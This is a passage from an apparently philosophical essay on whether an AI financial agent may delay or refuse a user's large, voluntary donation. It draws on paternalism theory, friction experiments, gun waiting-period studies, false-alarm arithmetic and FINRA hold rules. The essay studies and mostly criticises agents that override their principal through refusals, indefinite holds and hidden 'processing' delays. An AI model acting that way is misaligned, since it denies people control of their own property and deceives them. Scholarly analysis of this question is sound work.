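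Motive matters for a refusal as it does for a hold. Groll allows that Rob may not be acting paternalistically, or at least not straightforwardly, if he mainly wants to avoid helping Fatima harm herself. A company could likewise refuse Mara's transfer because it doesn't want to assist a fraud, but it can't use this defence if the refusal comes from a check meant to protect her.

Groll goes further than Shiffrin. He argues that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely or mainly for their own good, unless they authorise someone else to do so. On his view, Rob wrongs Fatima whichever keys he hides. Groll says surprise parties are acceptable because people normally have implicit permission to give them. Partners also authorise each other to look after them, and students authorise a professor to set work for their benefit. Mara may have given her agent some authority when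 she hired it, but hiring it to carry out her orders isn't obviously permission to refuse them for her own good.

Shiffrin's and Groll's views explain why a refusal can be disrespectful even when it leaves someone with plenty of options. But paternalism, as defined so far, requires interference with liberty or autonomy. A refusal interferes with both if Mara can't get round it, but hardly interferes with either if she can get round it in five minutes.

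### How alternatives change the cost of a refusal

If Mara can send the money without the agent, a hold costs her either what she loses by waiting or what it costs to go around the agent, whichever is smaller. Suppose she can log in to her bank and make the transfer herself, which takes time she values at $10. A ten-day hold then costs her $10 rather than $6,050, and a permanent refusal also costs her $10.

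Now suppose she has to close her account with the company and move her savings elsewhere, which takes ten days. Leaving then takes as long as a ten-day hold and exposes the match to the same risk, so the refusal costs her at least $6,050, even though the company can say that she is free to leave. If nobody but the agent can move the money, she can't make the gift at all, and the refusal is coercive in the same way as a frozen bank account.

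We therefore can't tell from the agent's behaviour alone whether a refusal leaves Mara free. The same refusal to make a transfer could be a minor inconvenience to one customer and stop another from making it at all. A company that wants to refuse without coercing anyone should make sure that customers can easily take their money back and that the agent tells them how.

Mara can use an alternative only if she knows she needs one. Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, notes that nudging can seem underhanded, whereas coercion is generally open. If the agent tells Mara it won't send the money, she can try her bank. If it tells her the payment is "processing" while it waits for her enthusiasm to fade, she may do nothing until the match has gone. The hidden delay leaves her with fewer real options than an open refusal does, even though it looks gentler.

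A refusal constrains her much more if one agent holds all of her accounts, and perhaps also pays her rent, reads her post and deals with other companies for her. Leaving it would then disrupt most of her life, and she might give up the gift to avoid that. She would also need money to live on while she switched, and the agent would control that money too. Even switching to another company might not help if its agent runs on the same underlying model and refuses for the same reason.

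The agent has become the only way for Mara to use her own property, partly because she trusted it to follow her instructions. Its refusal is therefore not comparable to a friend's refusal to give her a lift. The more she depends on the agent, the more its refusal resembles hiding her keys.

### Conly's defence of coercion

Some philosophers would accept that the agent coerces Mara but argue that it may be right to do so. Conly (2013) makes the best-known case for this kind of paternalism in *Against Autonomy*. If the person next to you is about to drink antifreeze and refuses to believe your warning, she says, you should grab his arm. She thinks many ordinary bad choices are similar, because people reason badly in predictable ways and information often doesn't help. She would ban cigarettes, which about 20 per cent of American adults still smoked when she was writing, despite warnings and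 high taxes.

Conly sets four tests for a coercive measure:

1. It prevents something that really is opposed to the person's own long-term ends.
2. It works, both in stopping the activity and in producing the benefit.
3. Its benefits are greater than its costs, including psychological costs.
4. It is the most efficient way to achieve the result.

Her clearest example of success is New York City's ban on added trans fats in restaurants, which took effect in 2008. Trans fats greatly increase the risk of heart disease, and hardly anyone particularly likes them. A year-long campaign to persuade restaurants to stop using them had failed. After the ban, the share of restaurants using them fell from 50 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

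A refusal to send Mara's money does much worse on these tests. The first test requires the agent to go by Mara's own ends, however odd they are. Conly can't understand why anyone collects licence plates, but she wouldn't stop them. If Mara is manic, or wrongly believes that the movement runs hospitals, the gift may well defeat ends she still has. But if she has read about the movement and changed her mind, her ends are what is in dispute. Davies argues that the line between correcting someone's means and correcting her ends becomes unclear when predictions are uncertain. That is a problem here because the agent can't say what Mara's long-term ends are without predicting whether her new commitment will last.

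The agent may fail the second test too. Conly says banning cupcakes would be pointless if people replaced them with layer cake. If Mara responds to a refusal by borrowing money for the gift, she will end up worse off than if the agent had sent the gift. On the third test, the $6,050 counts against a ten-day hold, as does any distress the hold causes. The benefit is doubtful if nobody can show that the gift is a mistake.

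The fourth test is more favourable to a firm response. Conly doesn't treat coercion as a last resort, because people may prefer being forced to do something to being constantly hectored about it. Cornell doesn't share her general view, but two of his examples support her on this point. In one, a husband cancels his overworked wife's unimportant Friday meeting, takes her briefcase and pulls her away to go sailing. In the other, he never forces her to do anything but keeps steering her away from work by hiding her phone, getting their daughter to say she misses her and not passing on messages. Cornell finds the second husband more objectionable, even though he uses less force, because Cornell thinks paternalism is wrong mainly for insulting people by treating them as unable to judge for themselves.

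The second husband is also sneaky, so the examples don't show that persistence alone makes the difference. But they suggest that a single one-day freeze, imposed openly, might treat Mara better than three weeks of small obstacles, even if she could click past each one.

Two other parts of Conly's argument are reasons not to use it for value-stability checks. She wants an elected government to make coercive rules and rejects individuals going around interfering with each other, but Mara can't vote for the people who design her agent. Conly also refuses to extend her argument to arranged marriages or to keeping people out of careers they seem to have no talent for. She says nobody knows enough to predict who will be happy, and points out that J. K. Rowling received twelve rejections. She adds that losing the partner or work they want hurts people a great deal. Joining a movement is more like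 choosing a career than eating trans fats, so by Conly's own reasoning an agent should be very reluctant to treat what Mara has come to care about as a reason to stop her.

### Sunstein's reply

Sunstein replies to coercive paternalists that someone who rejects a nudge may well have good reasons, and may know best how to live her own life. He sees this as a reason to keep options open unless the evidence for a mandate or ban is very strong, as he thinks it may be for seatbelts.

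Mara's reaction to a warning is therefore itself evidence. If the agent tells her that the gift is irreversible and the movement runs no hospitals, and she still wants to go ahead, it has learned that these facts don't matter enough to change her mind. To refuse her anyway, it would need evidence about as good as the evidence for seatbelts. It might have that if she shows clear signs of mania, but it has no evidence that strong about whether a healthy person who has thought about a movement would be better off not supporting it.

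Sunstein also points out that people choose whether to make choices. If Mara had told the agent to manage her routine investments without consulting her, doing so would respect her wishes. But her order about the $120,000 shows that she wants to make this decision herself.

Conly would reply that Sunstein's caution leaves people without help when a nudge fails. She has a point about smokers, many of whom wish they had never started, but her argument is weaker when the only sign of a person's error is that she disagrees with her former self.

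### Warning signs from Rizzo and Whitman

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman are much more sceptical of paternalism than Sunstein is. In *Escaping Paternalism*, they complain that defenders of paternalism use the word so loosely that it covers even helpful directions to the subway. They suggest judging how dangerous an intervention is by its features, whatever people call it. An intervention is more troubling if it is uninvited, coercive or imposed by someone else, if it comes from a monopoly or the state, or if it manipulates people instead of informing them.

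Mara's check is uninvited if the company switched it on without asking her. It is less worrying if she looked for an agent that would challenge her, although inviting it to ask questions doesn't give it permission to refuse her orders.

Whether the sign about monopoly applies depends on how many agents Mara can realistically choose from. Rizzo and Whitman use shop refunds as evidence that competing sellers respond to what customers want. No general law in the United States requires shops to take goods back, but most do, with exceptions such as underwear and perishable food. If competing companies offered agents with different checks, and customers could switch easily, the checks that survived might likewise be ones that people found useful. An agent that holds all of Mara's accounts doesn't face that competitive pressure.

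Whether the check is coercive depends on her alternatives and on what the delay costs her. The one-day hold that costs $105 is barely coercive, but a refusal she can't get around plainly is. The agent would also be manipulating her if it held her order without telling her about the match so that the offer would lapse. The agent does better on the sign about the state because it belongs to a private company, but that hardly helps someone who can't leave.

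These signs are useful for deciding how much evidence the agent needs before it intervenes, but they can't separate soft paternalism from hard because none of them shows whether Mara's choice is voluntary. If Mara can bypass the agent in five minutes, it may delay her order on fairly weak grounds for suspicion, but if it is her only route to her savings, it needs specific evidence that something is wrong with her decision.

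## What experiments show about delays and prompts

When the agent interrupts Mara's order, she may change her mind for a reason, such as learning that the movement runs no hospitals. She may give up because the waiting and questions have worn her down. Or she may go ahead, either because she thought again and confirmed her choice or because she clicked through without reading. Friction supports her autonomy if it makes her reconsider, and undermines it if it only wears her down.

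Experiments can separate these outcomes better than a company's records can, because researchers can watch what people do during an interruption and ask them about it. Most of the recent experiments study people who write with AI. Writing is very different from giving away savings, but the experiments do show how people use a pause.

### Friction that makes people think

A delay gives people time to think, but they may not use it. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested whether waiting is enough. They asked 398 people to write an essay about the four-day working week and then look for errors in eight passages without AI help. One group wrote the essay without AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot the whole time they were writing.

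At first, the chatbot coached everyone else but wouldn't write text for them. Some people unlocked the writing feature by giving a position and a supporting argument, a design the researchers call Engage-to-Unlock. The rest got the feature after the same delay as someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group, regardless of what they had written by then.

| | Time spent writing | Time spent checking passages | Share of essay copied from the AI |
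|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 22.6 minutes | 21.0 minutes | None |
| **Ordinary chatbot** | 23.3 minutes | 22.2 minutes | 47% |
| **Unlocked by effort** | 28.0 minutes | 17.4 minutes | 27% |
| **Unlocked by waiting** | 27.6 minutes | 20.3 minutes | 25% |

The delay often ended before people had a view. Of the 60 people in the waiting group who received the writing feature, 38 had not yet written down a position with an argument for it, and 16 of those had written nothing. When people later checked the passages, those who had been required to produce an argument were about three minutes faster than those who had only waited, and about as accurate.

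This is only moderate evidence that effort works better than waiting. Su and colleagues recruited the waiting group separately, and a timer fault stopped 14 of its 94 members from getting the feature. In a survey straight after the essay, people in the Engage-to-Unlock group reported more effort than those with the ordinary chatbot, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in reported frustration, disruption or control. The researchers didn't ask them again weeks later.

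The experiment gives designers some reason to end a hold when Mara answers a question rather than after a fixed time. But 9 of the 107 people in the Engage-to-Unlock group never met the requirement. They lost only a writing feature, while Mara would lose the use of her money. Someone who knows exactly what she wants but explains it badly could be stuck, especially if software judges her explanation, as it did in the experiment. In an ordinary case, the agent could release the money when Mara answers or after a day, whichever comes first.

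Questions can also make people do more of their own thinking. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with no AI, and with six chatbots that added friction to every exchange. One of the six replied only with questions. The others required a prompt of at least 20 words, asked for the person's own draft answer first, limited each reply to a sentence, hid it after 15 seconds, or showed it only while the person held down four keys.

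People rated their sense of owning the text at 2.00 out of 5 with the ordinary chatbot and 4.25 with the one that only asked questions. Their average score on a later memory test of their own writing rose from 0.38 to 0.78 out of 1. But one participant had already settled on an argument and wanted facts to support it, so the questions got in the way. Mara may well be in the same position, since she has usually made up her mind by the time she gives an order.

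### Friction that makes people give up

All six of Chen and Gero's designs increased workload and frustration. On average, people took longer with each design than when writing without AI, so the friction removed the main advantage of using a chatbot. One participant dealt with the 15-second limit by writing the paragraph without the chatbot's text.

That may be a good result if the aim is to make people rely less on AI, but the participant stopped using the help because it had become too much trouble, not because they had reconsidered. If Mara's agent were as tiresome, she might send the money through her bank or drop the gift, and neither choice would show whether her new values were her own.

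How soon people give up may depend on temperament. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) gave six designers an AI tool for generating ideas. After an ordinary version, the designers tried one that hid every second word, one that revealed its text a word at a time, and one that answered in cryptic metaphors. One designer treated the metaphors as a "mini-game", and another liked being free to take them wherever she wanted. A third found the friction "just annoying", and a fourth gave up on the metaphors because he found them too taxing to interpret.

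Kocaballi and colleagues suggest that people differ in how readily they treat an obstacle as an invitation, partly because they differ in how well they tolerate ambiguity. The designer who found the friction annoying had copied the AI's answers word for word in the ordinary version. She may have needed the friction most, but she was among the least willing to accept it. The study had six participants, so this is only a hypothesis. They all tried the versions in the same order, so tiredness may explain why the fourth designer gave up on the last one.

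If the hypothesis is right, a check will stop more impatient people than patient ones, even when their orders are equally voluntary. An agent that took a cancelled order as a sign of unstable values would partly be measuring patience. Interviews in both studies took place right after the tasks, so we don't know whether anyone was glad of the friction a month later.

### Going ahead unchanged

A short pause may not change what people do. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start answering. The length of the delay made no significant difference to how many prompts people wrote or how often they edited prompts or copied text. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, only five described using it productively, for example to plan their next question.

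The delay did affect how thoughtful people found the answers, although the same model wrote them all. They rated them 5.76 out of 7 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. About 31 per cent of those who noticed the delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. A one-day hold is very different from a 20-second wait, but Mara may give a warning more weight than it deserves if the agent delivers it after a long pause.

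Many people also put up with friction rather than change what they are doing. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2026) asked 29 people to write prompts for AI-generated short stories. To submit a prompt of fewer than 150 words, they had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The median prompt was 15 words long with no penalty, 35 with the button and 49 with the slider. Everyone tried the version without a penalty first, so practice may explain some of the increase.

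Even so, 16 of the 29 (55 per cent) didn't change the length of their prompt after they first tried to press the button, and only one of those 16 had written enough to avoid the wait. They may have been happy with their short prompts or thought holding a button was easier than writing, but the final word count can't show which.

People felt more ownership of the stories when there was a penalty. Ownership was more closely related to how hard they had worked than to how much they had written. One participant said the slider slightly deepened their connection with the story because it took work. So an agent shouldn't end a hold by asking Mara whether the decision feels like her own, since she might say yes partly because the hold was tiresome.

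The closest match to Mara's agent is software that asks for permission before it acts, and the evidence on it is discouraging. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only three of 16 AI agent users said they read permission prompts carefully, and that 13 clicked "Always Allow" to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak review by users contributed to the problem in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some prompts showed only a command, without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

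These samples are small or unusual, and the 290 reports leave out every case in which a prompt prevented a mistake. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, supports the same explanation. It suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than greater trust in the agent. It also recommends showing users whether they can undo an action, and saving stronger warnings for those they can't.

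If Mara has already confirmed 19 payments this month, her twentieth "yes" is weak evidence that she thought about it. Value-stability checks therefore need to be rare for her answers to mean much.

### The experiments these build on

Checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" in medicine and aviation interrupt people before they act on a first impression. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. In 2021 Buçinca and her co-authors applied them to people who take advice from an AI. One design made people wait before seeing the AI's suggestion so that they would think about the problem first.

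According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), these designs reduced people's reliance on poor advice more than ordinary explanations did, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. Newer experiments only partly confirm this trade-off. Chen and Gero found more frustration with every design, whereas Su and colleagues found no significant increase, and some of the designers in Kocaballi's study enjoyed the friction. People might also dislike an interruption at the time but appreciate it later, which a rating taken right after the task would miss.

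Accuracy prompts are much lighter interventions. For example, researchers might ask people whether one headline is accurate, then ask which other headlines they would share. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled 20 experiments by their own group, with 26,863 participants. The prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by 10 per cent, and the effect didn't significantly fade over successive headlines. These figures don't show whether people later approved of the prompts.

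*How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* describes an independent attempt to repeat a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues. The first round of data showed no significant effect. After a second round, the effect appeared but was about half as large as in the original. Accuracy prompts therefore probably work, though less well than the early results suggested.

Why accuracy reminders work matters more for Mara than how large their effect is. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* compares two explanations of why people share false news. A reminder should help if people aren't thinking about accuracy, but it should make no meaningful difference if they know a story is false and want to share it anyway. The experiments favour inattention as the explanation.

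A reminder that Mara can't get her $120,000 back should work in much the same way. It may stop her if she had overlooked that fact, but it shouldn't affect a decision she made with the fact in mind, which is what a soft paternalist wants from a check. *The case against efficiency*, a review of friction on social media, calls prompts like this cognitive friction and distinguishes them from structural friction, which changes how a system works. A hold on Mara's money is structural, so it delays her whether or not she has overlooked anything.

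People who install the app "one sec" choose to have their use of other apps interrupted. When they try to open an app they want to use less, one sec makes them wait a few seconds and asks whether they still want to open it. In a six-week field study of 280 users, people closed the app they were trying to open at the pause in an average of 36 per cent of attempts. RESET's *Good for Both the Climate and Well-Being* reports that the number of openings fell by 57 per cent, and that one sec's developers helped to run the study.

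Attempts abandoned at the pause can't explain the whole fall. If 36 per cent of attempts ended there, 64 per cent went through. For openings to drop to 43 per cent of the original number, attempts must also have fallen by about a third (0.43 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.67). TIME likewise reports that part of the reduction came from people trying to open the apps less often. They may have lost the habit or found the pause too irritating.

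RESET also reports that users said they were more satisfied, which is the closest any of these studies comes to asking whether people later approved. But these users had installed the app because they wanted to be interrupted, so their answers are a poor guide to how Mara would feel about a check she never chose.

People also tire of friction they once wanted. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* describes another self-control app, with 472 users who checked in daily. Of these, 252 had switched off its reminders or set them never to appear. Some may no longer have needed reminders, but others had probably tired of them.

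### Waiting periods for guns

In all these experiments, people could correct most mistakes afterwards. Waiting periods for buying guns, by contrast, can delay an act that nobody can undo. Researchers study these laws by comparing deaths in states that adopted or repealed them with deaths in other states.

The argument for a wait is that anger and suicidal impulses usually pass. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) studied changes to state laws between 1970 and 2014, when a typical wait was two to seven days. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 per cent and gun suicides by 7 to 11 per cent. The suicide result is less secure because it didn't hold up when they allowed for a separate trend in each state.

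*The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) used county death records from 1959 to 2019 and found a larger effect. Gun suicides fell by 12 per cent, or 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people, with no sign that people switched to other methods. Longer waits were associated with larger reductions, as we would expect if suicidal crises pass with time.

Some of their other results are hard to explain this way. After states repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5 per cent, but suicides by other methods, which the laws had never delayed, rose by 12.6 per cent. Something else was probably changing in those states as well.

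The evidence on age also conflicts. Hadah and colleagues estimate a 40 per cent reduction among people aged 55 and over. NBER's *Impulsivity, Firearm Purchase Delay Laws, and Suicides* summarises work by Donohue, Cai and Ravi, who find a reduction of about 8 per cent at age 20 that fades with age and becomes a small increase by 90. Their finding fits better with the idea that delays work by interrupting impulses, since young people are generally more impulsive.

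ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* reports a smaller estimate by Arnold and Priestley, who found that the laws reduced gun suicides by about 5 per cent and all suicides by about 2 per cent. The laws had the most effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, presumably because people who lived closer could buy guns across the border.

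*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of earlier reviews, rates five of the six reviews that cover firearms as critically low in quality. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a more favourable review, which found "moderate evidence" that waiting periods reduce gun suicides. Waiting periods seem to prevent some deaths, though nobody knows very precisely how many.

If that is right, some people who would have killed themselves on Monday no longer wanted to by Friday, even without anyone arguing with them. They resemble Feinberg's drunk, whose judgment returns by morning. Death records can't distinguish people who reconsidered from people who gave up because buying a gun was too much trouble. This matters less when the act is fatal, because anyone still alive can still reconsider. Mara's gift is hard to reverse but far less grave, so this reasoning supports wearing her down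 much less.

Unlike a mood, some influences also don't fade in a few days. Mara's stimulator would have the same setting on Friday unless someone changed it, and in the chatbot version she might spend the wait talking to the chatbot.

### Haste, habit and changed values

These studies are about people who act in haste, from habit or because they rely too much on an AI, and they hardly address changes in values. Someone who closes a distracting app already wanted to use it less, and most people who nearly share a false headline would presumably rather share a true one. Friction helps them act on values they already have, but it may not help Mara work out whether a new value is really hers.

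The researchers could also usually tell what counted as an improvement, because they knew which headlines were false and which passages contained errors. Nobody knows the right answer for Mara's order. If half of all recent converts to a cause cancelled their gifts after a week's hold, that alone wouldn't show whether the hold had helped them.

In a better experiment, researchers could recruit people who had recently changed their minds about a cause and wanted to give money to it. They could randomly assign them to give at once, to wait a week, or to answer questions about what had changed their minds. They would count someone who cancelled as having reconsidered if she could name a fact she had overlooked, and as having given up if she said giving had become too much trouble.

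Researchers should also ask all participants a year later whether they approved of the interruption, though the interruption itself might have caused that approval. The reasons participants gave when they made the decision would be better evidence.

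## How long a check may last and how many people it wrongly stops

Soft paternalism lets the agent hold Mara's order only until it knows whether the order is voluntary. If the order is voluntary, the agent must send the money, whatever she has chosen. A check that starts for a good reason can therefore become hard paternalism just because nobody decided how it should end.

### Two ways to end a check

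Under one release rule, the agent tells Mara its concern and asks, "Do you understand this, and do you still want to send the money?" If she understands and says yes, it sends the money. Under another, the agent keeps talking to her until she agrees to wait, give less or cancel.

Under the second rule, the check ends only when Mara gives an answer the designers approve of. If she gives a clear and informed yes, she has shown that her order is voluntary, but the agent still holds it. That is hard paternalism, even if the conversation is as friendly as one under the first rule and both take ten minutes.

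Few designers would write the second rule on purpose, but they could easily end up with it. An agent that has to judge whether Mara "really understands" might treat disagreement as a failure to understand. It might accept her yes on Monday and then hold the same order again on Tuesday for the same reason. To find such faults, designers could test the agent with the calmest, best-informed and firmest yes they can think of. If the agent still holds the money, the check is in effect a refusal.

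An agent will probably accept a cancellation more readily than a confirmation. This is fairly reasonable, because Mara can usually give the money next month if she cancels today, but she can't get it back once she has given it. The reason is weaker if she would lose a matching donation by cancelling, and the agent should then make sure she knows that.

A simple yes isn't always enough, though, because someone who is manic or has fallen for a swindle may readily say yes. The rule for ending the hold has to fit the defect the agent suspects. In the stimulator version, a clinic's finding that Mara isn't manic should end the hold, even if she keeps the new setting. If the chatbot told her that the movement runs hospitals, the hold should end once she has seen the movement's accounts and thought about them away from the chatbot.

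The agent should tell Mara at the start what would end the hold. Otherwise it can keep asking for more each time she satisfies it.

Sometimes the evidence will stay unclear, for example if the clinic can't tell whether Mara is mildly manic or just happy. The outcome then depends on what happens when the time limit runs out. If her order lapses, the agent can defeat any order by investigating slowly. If the agent must send the money unless the evidence against the order has become stronger, a slow investigation can delay Mara but can't stop her. The second default fits soft paternalism better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Mill put the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind.

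Feinberg's "voluntary enough" standard can justify a longer time limit when an act is graver or harder to undo, but there still has to be a limit. No amount of waiting can expose a lasting change in a person's values.

### How often people reverse themselves anyway

If an agent treats a reversal as a warning sign, its designers need to know how often people reverse themselves when nothing is wrong. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and co-authors asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The study described each patient by eight features, such as the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes.

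Participants judged 60 pairs in each session, and the analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people wouldn't remember the pairs. The reversal rate, which is how often a person departed from their own usual answer to a repeated pair, averaged about 6 to 20 per cent, depending on the pair. For example, someone who saw a pair ten times and chose Patient A eight times would have a reversal rate of 20 per cent.

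People were least consistent about pairs that involved many trade-offs. Those who took longer to answer also tended to be slightly less consistent. An agent therefore shouldn't assume that a person who wavers has been careless, since she may be thinking hard about a difficult question.

The researchers used a second measure to look for changes in how people made decisions. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, which estimated how much weight she gave to each feature. They then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs, and corrected for the agreement they would expect by chance:

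Model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 85 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, the score is 0.35 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7.

Using both measures helps separate noise from real change. If a person's answers to the repeated pairs vary but her model stays much the same, she is probably weighing the same considerations each time and wavering over close calls. When the researchers split the participants at the median on each measure, 55 people had unsteady answers but steady models, 49 had steady answers but shifting models, 147 were steady on both, and 153 were unsteady on both.

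Even a shift in someone's model doesn't prove that her values have changed. Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired and wanted a shortcut. Keswani and co-authors conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right for a particular person from her choices alone, and also need to know her reasons. Mara's payment history has the same limitation, because it records what she chose but not why.

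The range of 6 to 20 per cent measures how often participants changed their answers. It is not a false-alarm rate for value-stability checks, meaning the share of sound orders that a check stops, because the study had no check and a sensible one wouldn't react to every changed answer. The participants were also judging imaginary strangers over a few days, while Mara changed her mind about a movement over a year and is spending her own savings. The study does show that reversals are common among people who are paying attention, since it excluded sessions in which people failed attention checks.

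False alarms would probably affect some people much more than others. When the researchers trained one type of model on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people steady on both. An agent that tried to predict its principal's values would presumably make the most mistakes about people who often change their minds, and might stop them most often.

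### Why most of the people stopped may be false alarms

Even a fairly accurate check can stop mostly the wrong people if tampering is rare. Suppose agents examine 10,000 large orders, 2 per cent of which come from values that someone or something has tampered with. The check flags 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. All these figures are assumptions, and the 10 per cent doesn't come from the kidney study.

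The check flags 180 of the 200 tampered orders and 980 of the other 9,800. It therefore stops 1,160 people, of whom only 180, or about 16 per cent, are true cases. The other 84 per cent are like Mara in the version where she read a book and changed her mind.

The result depends heavily on some of the assumptions and very little on others:

| | True cases stopped | People wrongly stopped | True cases as a share of all stops |
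|---|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| **Only 0.2% of orders tampered** | 18 | 998 | 2% |
| **10% of orders tampered** | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| **Every true case caught** | 200 | 980 | 17% |
| **Only 1% of the other orders flagged** | 180 | 98 | 65% |

Designers would do far more for the people who are stopped by narrowing the trigger than by improving detection. For instance, the check could require both a change of mind and a specific sign, such as a new stimulator setting. Improving detection alone, even enough to catch all 20 tampered orders that the check missed, would raise the share of true cases among the people stopped only from 16 to 17 per cent.

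Nobody knows how common tampering is. If the figure is closer to 0.2 per cent than to 2 per cent, a check this accurate would be wrong about 98 of every 100 people it stopped. Some of the people it rightly stopped would still make their gifts after learning what had influenced them, so the check would protect fewer than 180 people from gifts they didn't want to make.

A quick question can spare many wrongly stopped people a long hold. Suppose the agent asks all 1,160 people it stopped about the specific warning sign. Based on their answers, it clears 90 per cent of those it wrongly stopped, but also mistakenly clears 20 per cent of the true cases. It then releases 882 people with nothing wrong after a short conversation and lets 36 tampered orders through. That leaves 98 wrongly stopped people and 144 true cases, so about 60 per cent of those who face a longer hold are true cases.

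### Weighing the people helped against the people stopped

In *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003), the economist Colin Camerer and four co-authors defend what they call asymmetric paternalism. They favour rules that greatly help people who are making a mistake and cost everyone else little or nothing. If we leave out the expense of running a rule and its effect on company profits, their test is:

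pB > (1 − p)C

- p is the share of the people affected who are making a mistake.
- B is the average benefit to each of them.
- C is the average cost to each of the others.

In the original example, p is about 0.16 among the people the check stops, so B must exceed 980 ÷ 180, or about 5.4, times C. For Mara's one-day hold, C is $105, so the benefit to each true case must exceed about $570. For her ten-day hold, C is $6,050, so the benefit must exceed about $33,000.

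The longer hold could fail the test even though Mara's gift is $120,000, because B is an average over all the true cases, including those in which the hold achieves nothing. If everyone's gift were as large as Mara's and a ten-day hold saved the money in only a quarter of true cases, B would be $30,000 and the hold would fail.

Camerer and his co-authors discuss cooling-off periods, which let buyers in some sales cancel during the first few days. An agent could sometimes arrange something similar. If the movement and the matching donor both agreed to treat Mara's gift as a pledge that she could withdraw within a week, she could secure the match immediately and still have time to reconsider. This would greatly reduce the burden on people with nothing wrong, while still giving people with a real problem a chance to change their minds.

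Feinberg would probably object to deciding by such calculations. In *Harm to Self*, he compares a person's authority over her life to a nation's sovereignty over its territory, which even a small invasion violates, whatever good it does. If Mara has simply read about the movement and changed her mind, she is one of the 980, and the hold does nothing for her. It may help 180 strangers, but a paternalistic reason for stopping her has to be based on her own good.

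This objection is weaker at the start of a check, when the agent can't yet tell which group Mara is in. Feinberg allows a brief stop when there are real grounds for doubt, and whether the grounds are real depends partly on how often the trigger is wrong. A trigger that is wrong 98 times out of 100 gives the agent very little reason to doubt any particular person.

The objection is much stronger once Mara has shown that her order is voluntary. The agent no longer has to treat her as having a 16 per cent chance of being a true case, because it now has information about her in particular. If it still keeps her money on the grounds that the policy does more good than harm overall, it is overriding her choice because of other people's mistakes.

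### Holds that brokers already place on their clients

Financial firms already put some clients' orders on hold to protect those clients. In the United States, brokerage firms are regulated by FINRA, a not-for-profit body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, usually called Rule 2165, has applied since 2018. It covers clients aged 65 or older, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes have an impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests.

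A firm may hold such a client's payment or trade if it reasonably believes someone is exploiting her financially or will try to. Exploitation includes getting control of her money through deception, intimidation or undue influence. The firm must begin an internal review immediately. Within two business days, it must explain the hold to everyone authorised to use the account and to any trusted contact the client has named, unless it can't reach them or suspects them of the exploitation.

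The hold can last 15 business days at first. The firm can add 10 more if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also notified a state regulator, a state agency or a court. The hold can therefore last up to 55 business days, or 11 weeks, unless an authority shortens or lengthens it.

A value-stability check could sensibly copy this system, in which a longer hold requires better evidence and eventually the involvement of someone outside the firm. It could also copy FINRA's limit on what a firm may freeze. FINRA tells firms to let through payments they have no reason to suspect, such as regular bills. By the same principle, Mara's agent should keep paying her rent while it holds her gift.

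The rule is a worse model for release, because no clause ends the hold when a client has heard the warning and still wants to go ahead. A convincing answer from her might remove the firm's reasonable belief in exploitation, and the firm then couldn't justify extending the hold. But the rule doesn't specify how much weight the firm should give her answer.

In January 2026, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) proposed up to three more extensions of 30 business days each, for a total of 145 business days, or 29 weeks. To get each one, a firm would need to have asked the relevant authority for an update, received no response and still believe that someone was exploiting the client. The client could lose the use of her money for another six weeks because an agency hadn't replied, even if nobody had learned anything new about her. FINRA proposed the change because many investigations take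 more than a year. A slow investigation doesn't make the client's choice any less voluntary, though it does explain why firms want more time.

FINRA also proposed a "speed bump" for clients of any age when a firm reasonably believes that someone is trying to defraud them. It would last up to five business days, and its stated goal is to persuade the client to recognise the fraud and not proceed. Unless an authority or court extended it, the delay would end even if the client remained unconvinced, which makes it less worrying than a hold that lasts until the person gives the approved answer.

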